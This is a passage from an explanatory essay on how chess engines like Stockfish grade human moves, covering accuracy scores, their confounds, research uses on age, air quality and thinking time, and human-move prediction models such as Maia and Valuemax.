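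*How is accuracy in Analysis determined?* describes Chess.com's method but does not give a formula. Chess.com compares moves with the engine's top recommendations and processes the results with an algorithm called CAPS2. Under the original algorithm, a player who found the best move 40% of the time could score in single digits, and one who played very well but not perfectly often scored 99.9. The low scores upset players, and the high ones led to cheating allegations. Chess.com designed CAPS2 to feel like a school test, and most scores now fall between 50 and 95. A 99.9 under the old system therefore does not mean the same thing as a 99.9 under the new one, and neither is comparable with a score from Lichess.

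### What moves the score without a change in skill

The grade Stockfish gives a move can depend on the search depth, the engine version and the settings. In Regan's example from the 2008 title match, Stockfish 6 rated Kramnik's losing capture as good until it reached depth 15, so a shallower analysis would have given the move a near-perfect score. Stockfish's developers say that version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality, so a site that upgrades without changing its time limit gets the equivalent of a much longer search. If a user asks for the second-best move as well as the best, Stockfish uses part of its search on the alternative and finds the best move less reliably.

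Long games can raise accuracy. Suppose a player averages 85% over 40 moves and wins a rook. If the opponent plays on for another 30 moves and the player averages 98% because almost any move wins, the simple average rises to 90.6%. Lichess's weighting reduces this effect but does not remove it, and Lichess warns that weaker players may benefit because they are often more reluctant to resign.

Forced moves also raise the score, because Lichess's published method counts them, whereas XG excludes them when it calculates PR. Quiet draws have a similar effect. If both players exchange pieces and the evaluation stays near 0.00, almost every move scores close to 100%, even if neither player had a difficult decision.

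A player's accuracy score also depends on the opponent's play. An opponent who blunders early leaves the player with easy decisions, which is one reason Lichess tells users that a score of 96% isn't necessarily a sign of cheating. A strong opponent creates problems that lower the score, so two grandmasters in a complicated game may score lower than two club players in a simple one.

*Ailed* (2026), which describes a chess engine with simulated emotions, shows how lopsided positions affect raw centipawn loss. Its human baseline is 7,748 Lichess games between players rated 950 to 1250, graded by Stockfish at depth 8. Players with a large advantage had more moves of similar quality to choose from, so fewer of their options were serious mistakes. The emotional engine's average loss also shrank in its worst positions, where it had little left to lose, although its play did not improve. Regan and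 colleagues had found that masters made larger errors when half a pawn ahead. Both results could hold if errors grow as a game moves away from equality and shrink once it is decided, but a depth of 8 is too shallow to settle the question.

### Age, air and remote play

Psychologists have long used chess to study thinking, partly because Elo ratings give them an objective measure of skill, as *Computers and chess masters* explains. An engine also grades each decision, so researchers can study how a particular evening or a few seconds' thought affects the quality of play.

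In *Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) used an engine to study how chess performance changes with age. According to the journal's release on Scimex, they compared the engine's choices with more than 1.6 million moves from over 24,000 professional games played between 1890 and 2014. Performance rose sharply until the early twenties, then levelled off, peaking at around 35, and declined at older ages. The World Economic Forum's *This study of 1.6 million chess moves found the age we hit* (2020) puts the start of the decline after 45.

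The finding that performance rises and then falls with age is fairly reliable, because the engine applied the same standard to every game and the researchers could follow individual players as they aged. If players came to resemble engines a little more each year, for instance because opening theory improved, the apparent peak would move to a later age, but a steady rise could not produce the later decline.

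Strittmatter and colleagues also found that performance improved over the twentieth century and that players developed earlier. They link the earlier development to when players were born, not when they played, and suggest that later generations gained experience faster through digital training. The link to birth year is less certain because a player's age is the year of the game minus the year of birth, so no dataset can separate steady trends in all three without a further assumption. Digital training also includes training with engines, so younger generations, like recent champions, may play more like the engine that grades them.

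Künn, Palacios and Pestel (2023), in *Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making*, put air sensors in a German church hall where a chess club held tournaments in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Each tournament had seven rounds, played on Monday evenings. They used Stockfish to grade about 30,000 moves by 121 players in 609 games, leaving out the first 14 moves of each game. The average player was 53 years old and rated 1685. They compared each player's moves on evenings with cleaner and dirtier air, controlling for temperature, noise, carbon dioxide, the opponent's rating and who was ahead.

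Players made a serious error on 8% of moves. An extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre raised that rate by 2.1 percentage points, or 26%, and made errors about 11% larger. The effect on the error rate was largest between moves 31 and 40, at 3.2 points, when players were short of time to complete the required 40 moves. The researchers estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in particles worsened play as much as a drop of 220 rating points.

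The researchers measured errors in two ways. The first was the difference in evaluation between Stockfish's move and the player's. The printed formula subtracts absolute values, which would treat a slip from 0.00 to −1.00 as no error. Only 0.7% of the differences were negative, however, so they presumably subtracted the evaluations themselves. The largest error was 107.78 pawns, more than the value of all the pieces on the board, presumably because the software expresses a forced mate as a huge number of pawns. They therefore took logarithms of the errors.

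The second measure was whether the software labelled a move as a mistake or blunder. It tracked skill better than the average error did, with a correlation of −0.63 with players' ratings, against −0.51. Künn and his co-authors attribute these labels to Stockfish, but its developers say that it provides only evaluations and moves, and that other programs add the labels. The 8% and 26% figures therefore depend on another program's thresholds.

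A bigger weakness is that the 30,000 moves come from only 21 evenings. Particle levels averaged 27 micrograms with a standard deviation of 13, but reached 70 on one evening. That evening accounts for about half of the total variation in particle levels, so anything else unusual about it could have strongly affected the result. The researchers used a statistical method suited to so few evenings, then repeated the analysis with outdoor pollution readings and games from Germany's top league from 2003 to 2019. They found the same pattern, including when they used only the variation in pollution caused by changes in the wind. The evidence that pollution worsens play is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 26% figure.

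In *Cognitive Performance in Remote Work*, Künn, Seel and Zegners (2022) used an engine to compare elite players' moves in online tournaments during the pandemic with their moves in earlier in-person events, including the World Rapid Championships of 2018 and 2019. The same players made worse moves online, and the researchers call the difference both statistically and economically significant. The effect shrank over time, which could mean that players adapted. Comparing players with themselves removes lasting differences in skill between players, but the online events also took place later, under different conditions and sometimes against different opponents.

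### Thinking time and move quality

In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) studied more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 in-person games between players rated at least 2500. They left out each player's first 15 moves and used Stockfish 17 at depth 22. Their main measure was whether the player chose the engine's best move. They compared each player's moves only with that player's other moves in the same game.

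The table shows how the chance of playing the best move changed with each extra minute of thought. The last column adjusts for the time left on the clock, the number of positions Stockfish had to search, and the gap between its best and second-best moves.

| Type of game | Moves | Change per extra minute | Change after these adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (at least two hours each) | 80,633 | −2.3 points | −1.8 points |
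| Rapid (typically 15 minutes) | 62,825 | −13.4 points | −10.8 points |
| Blitz (typically 3 minutes) | 73,945 | −66.6 points | −55.0 points |

A typical blitz player starts with three minutes, so the blitz figure is easier to understand as a drop of about 0.9 points per second. When the researchers instead ranked moves from fastest to slowest within each type of game, quality declined at a similar rate in all three.

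Players think longer when a position is hard for them, and hard positions produce more mistakes, as Anderson and colleagues found with tablebases. The link between slow moves and bad ones therefore does not mean that thinking makes moves worse. Sunde and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which online players spent more time on positions where searching improved most on an engine's first choice. In Sunde and colleagues' own study, controls did not remove the link between slow and bad moves. They conclude that some positions are difficult for humans in ways the engine's workload does not capture.

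The best-move measure, like the match rate in cheating tests, gives no credit for a move that is as good as the engine's. If players often hesitate between two equal moves, this would make slow moves look worse than they are. Accounting for the gap between the two best moves partly corrects for this, as does a separate test that measured the loss in pawns instead. The link remained negative in that test, in one with a shallower Stockfish search, and in one that replaced Stockfish with Maia, an engine that predicts human moves. A fault specific to Stockfish's choice of best move is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

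### What comparisons within a player or a game can correct

All four studies compare players with themselves. Stockfish's misjudgments cancel when one average is subtracted from the other if they affect a player equally under both conditions, as TD-Gammon's errors on similar plays did. Suppose a player's true average error is 20 centipawns in clean air and 25 in polluted air, and Stockfish's misjudgment of the player's style adds 6 centipawns a move. The measured errors will be 26 and 31, and the difference will still be 5. A different scale is also harmless if the researchers grade every game with the same version. If all the errors appeared 28% larger, the difference would be 28% larger too, but the percentage increase would stay the same.

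Random mistakes by the engine make a real effect look smaller. Suppose pollution raises the true rate of serious errors from 8% to 10%. If the engine catches 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags 2% of sound moves, it will report rates of 9.0% and 10.8%, a rise of 1.8 points instead of 2. If the engine's mistakes do not depend on air quality, they should not create an effect where none exists.

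Subtracting one average error from the other gives the wrong difference when the condition under study also changes the kind of positions players reach. Suppose a player's true average errors are 20 centipawns in clean air and 25 in polluted air, and Stockfish overstates the errors by 6 centipawns only in blocked positions. If blocked positions make up half of the player's moves in clean air and all of them in polluted air, the reported averages are 23 and 31, so the difference is 8 instead of 5. Pollution can also cause early blunders, after which players choose moves in lopsided positions, where the typical error is different. Künn, Palacios and Pestel reduce this problem by adjusting for who was ahead before each move. Their results also hold when they adjust for an error by the opponent on the previous move, which matters because both players breathe the same air.

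Comparing a player's games at 20 and at 40 does not correct for any changes in opening theory, thinking time or training with engines. Comparisons within a single game avoid these problems, so the study of thinking time is less vulnerable to changes between eras than the study of age.

The gap between two opponents' accuracy scores in the same game adds little information beyond who won, even though the engine, settings and game length are the same for both. Chess has no luck, and the Win% after one player's move is also the Win% before the other's, so Win% changes only through the players' moves. If a game starts at 50% and White wins, Black must have lost about 50 points more than White in total. Over 40 moves each, that is 1.25 points a move, whether both played superbly or both played badly. In a draw, the totals are about equal. The two scores together can still show how good the game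 was.

Stockfish values a move by how well Stockfish itself could play on from it, and no choice of comparison corrects for that assumption. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) tested the assumption with 20 players and 600 games. Players had help based on Stockfish's recommendations in some games, help from a strategy called Valuemax in others, and no help in the rest. Valuemax took account of how well the human was likely to continue. Below a rating of 2000, players won significantly more often with Valuemax than with Stockfish's help, and at the lowest level the gap was more than 35%. The strongest players did equally well with either. Twenty players are too few to establish the size of the gap at each level, and the simulations had predicted about 20% at every level. Still, weaker players can apparently win more games with moves that Stockfish rates below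 its own, and the accuracy formula would score those moves lower.

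## Maia: an engine trained to predict human moves

Valuemax could recommend moves that suited weaker players because it modeled how they would continue the game. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) introduced Maia, the first engine to predict human moves at a chosen level of skill. Maia provides a different reference standard, the moves that players of a given rating actually make.

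### Learning from human games

An AlphaZero-type network has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each legal move, and the value predicts the result of the game. During self-play, AlphaZero's policy learns to favour the moves that its search finds strongest. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg kept this design for Maia but trained it on human games from Lichess. Maia's policy therefore predicts which move a person is likely to play, and its value predicts how a game between people is likely to end.

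Maia's developers sorted the games into nine groups, one for each 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each group. They left out the fastest games and all moves made after either player had dropped below 30 seconds. Maia doesn't search and simply plays the move its policy ranks first. Even a short search of ten simulations made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, presumably because searching uncovers replies that people overlook. Showing the network each player's last six moves made its predictions about three points more accurate.

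The test used about 500,000 positions from December 2019 for each rating group. The table gives the share of human moves that each engine predicted correctly in the group where it did best.

| Engine | Best match rate | Players' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
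| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Chess sites often weaken an engine for beginners by limiting its search depth, but shallow versions of Stockfish did not predict beginners' moves well. Every version of Stockfish matched the moves of stronger players more often than those of weaker ones, and the versions that searched deepest were the best predictors at almost every level. A weakened Stockfish's mistakes are mostly not the ones people make. Maia's accuracy, by contrast, peaked close to the rating of the players it had learned from.

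### From 52% to 57%

In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Trained on 169 million games, it matched 53.25% of human moves on the original test games, averaged over three skill groups, compared with 51.39% for the best single Maia. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3 in *Chessformer*. It treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit of input, much as a language model treats words. They compared the models on 884,049 positions from blitz games.

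| Model | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Allie, from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), processes a game as a sequence of moves, as a language model processes text. GPT-3.5, a general language model, scored 53.7% on the same positions, better than Maia-2. Allie and GPT-3.5 had access to the earlier moves, but Maia-2 did not. Tang and colleagues had left earlier moves out of Maia-2 because they thought the effect was small, but Monroe and colleagues found that adding the seven previous positions improved accuracy substantially. Earlier moves help predict the next one because people follow plans.

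No model can predict close to 100% of human moves. If 50% of players in a position would choose one move, 30% a second and 20% a third, a perfect predictor that names one move would be right half the time. Stronger players are easier to predict, probably because they agree more often on the good moves. In *Matilda* (2026), which uses Maia-3 to guide search, Maia-3 matched 52% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61% by those rated 2500 to 2800. Above 2800 the rate fell to 58%.

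The Maia models were not trained on moves made in time trouble. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two networks of Maia-3's design on games that included such moves, and gave only one of them the players' clock times. That network matched 56.2% of the players' moves, compared with 55.5% for the other. When the player had less than 5% of the starting time left, the rates were 59.1% and 56.6%.

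### What a prediction adds to a grade

Suppose White, rated 1500, has three reasonable moves in an invented position. Stockfish evaluates them, Lichess's curve converts the evaluations into winning chances, and a model like Maia supplies the last column.

| Move | Evaluation | Winning chance lost | Chance that a 1500 player chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight sacrifice | +2.00 | 0 points | 5% |
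| Queen exchange | +1.20 | 6.8 points | 60% |
| Pawn advance | 0.00 | 17.6 points | 35% |

If White exchanges queens, Lichess's formula gives the move an accuracy of 74%. According to the prediction, only one player in twenty at this level would have found anything better, and the expected loss is 0.60 × 6.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 10.2 points. White lost only 6.8, so the move was better than average for the rating. In a position where 95% of such players find the best move, losing 6.8 points would be an unusual mistake.

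Regan's rating model makes a similar comparison, but it calculates the probabilities from the engine's evaluations. Maia learns them from the moves people chose, so it can account for a sacrifice being harder to see than a recapture of equal value. It still needs an engine to measure how much each move loses.

These probabilities are less reliable for a single position than across thousands. A stronger player should usually be more likely to find the best move, but in Tang and colleagues' sample, Maia's probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in only 1% of positions, compared with 27% for Maia-2. Some of the remaining drops in probability could be real, since Anderson and colleagues found endgame positions where stronger players blundered more often, but they found only a few.

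McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict blunders, which they defined as moves that lower the winning chance by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set in which half the moves were blunders, it was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone and 71.7% when it also had details such as the players' ratings, the time left and Stockfish's evaluation. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, a larger network predicted whether more than a tenth of players had blundered there, and was right 76.9% of the time. Maia's own move predictions were far worse at identifying blunders than these specialised networks. A low probability for the best move is therefore only a rough sign of difficulty, and can also mean that several moves are good.

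### Playing the same position out

Stockfish's +2.00 for the sacrifice assumes that White follows it up correctly. Suppose that White must find the only good move on each of the next two turns, and that a 1500 player finds the first 60% of the time and the second 50%. White then gets through both with a probability of 30%. If White scores 0.90 on average after finding both moves and 0.25 after missing one, the sacrifice is worth

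0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.445.

If players of this level score 0.65 on average after the queen exchange, exchanging queens gains White about a fifth of a point per game over the sacrifice, even though Stockfish rates the exchange 0.80 pawns worse. The sacrifice is better only for a player with at least a 62% chance of finding both follow-up moves. A 2500 player who finds the first 95% of the time and the second 90% of the time has an 86% chance of finding both, and should sacrifice.

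The opponent's likely mistakes also affect which move is best in practice. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) discusses a position in which AlphaZero, playing Black, forced a draw by pushing a pawn to g4, although several other moves also drew. A human commentator called g4 "in a practical sense the worst one" because the alternatives carried no risk and gave White chances to go wrong.

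### The argument for practical results, and the reply

Riis and Blass both wanted to judge a move by its chances against a fallible opponent. Their view implies that the right measure of a move is the average result when players like these finish the game. By that measure, the queen exchange is a good decision, and a grade that penalises it is wrong.

One objection is that such a grade applies only to one population at one time. If players rated 1500 learned the two follow-up moves next year, the exchange would become a mistake even though the position was the same. A grader would also have to choose whose opponents to assume. Nobody could train a Maia on Capablanca's contemporaries, because they left only thousands of games and Maia needed millions. The grade also depends on the time left on the clock. When Dziwniel and Lu gave their network the same positions with different amounts of time,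 its blunder rate rose from 5.2% with a full clock to 8.8% with 2% of the time left.

A practical grade can also be bad advice for someone who wants to improve. The 1500 player who always exchanges queens gets better results now but less practice at attacking. Some evidence also suggests that people seldom choose moves to suit the opponent. When Tang and colleagues changed only the opponent's rating, Maia-2's predicted move changed at most 6% of the time, compared with up to 22% when they changed the player's own.

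*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* took 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 rated within a tenth of a pawn of equality and compared White's results on Lichess with what the players' ratings predicted. The typical difference was about two percentage points, but in 71 positions it was at least five, in the same direction, in each of two groups of games that shared no accounts. One of the largest differences involves the fork trick, in which Black gives up a knight for a pawn and wins a piece back by attacking a bishop and a knight with one pawn. Black scored at least eight percentage points more than expected, about what an extra 80 rating points would bring.

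The differences measured in October 2025 reappeared in June 2026 at about 90% of their size, so they are stable over months. Only 38% carried over between players rated below 1500 and those above 1800, although most of that drop comes from noise in the smaller samples. The differences may also depend on who chooses the position. Black players who know the fork trick have often prepared it, and in positions like these the favoured side moves faster than usual while the other side stops to think, so someone who adopted the line only because of its statistics might gain less.

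### The two standards tested against each other

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* compared the two standards directly. Valuemax estimates human results with a network trained on 256 million Lichess positions. The simulations started from 500,000 positions in human games, replaced the next move with either Stockfish's choice or Valuemax's, and then had the network play both sides to the end 64 times. Valuemax's moves won more often than Stockfish's, by over two percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points at 2400. This test favours Valuemax because the same network picked its moves and played out the games, just as a backgammon rollout favours its own engine.

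When the strategies could step in repeatedly, Stockfish's moves did better once they replaced about half of all moves for players rated 800, or about one in twenty for players rated 2400. A player with that much help no longer has to find the difficult follow-up moves alone.

The experiment with 20 human players was a stronger test, but it used unusual positions. The researchers picked 100 in which the network's predicted win rate was at least 20 percentage points higher after Valuemax's move than after Stockfish's. The gap of more than 35 points at the lowest level therefore applies to positions chosen to produce a gap, and the simulations suggest a gap of only a point or two in ordinary positions. The participants also played against the network, whose mistakes Valuemax was designed to anticipate, rather than against other people.

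Selecting the positions with the largest predicted gaps also selects those where the network's predictions are most wrong, which may be why the strongest participants showed no gap. Each rating group played only about 60 or 70 games with each strategy, so the difference between two strategies has a standard error of about eight points. A true gap of 20 points is therefore unlikely for the strongest players, but a gap of two or three points would not have shown up.
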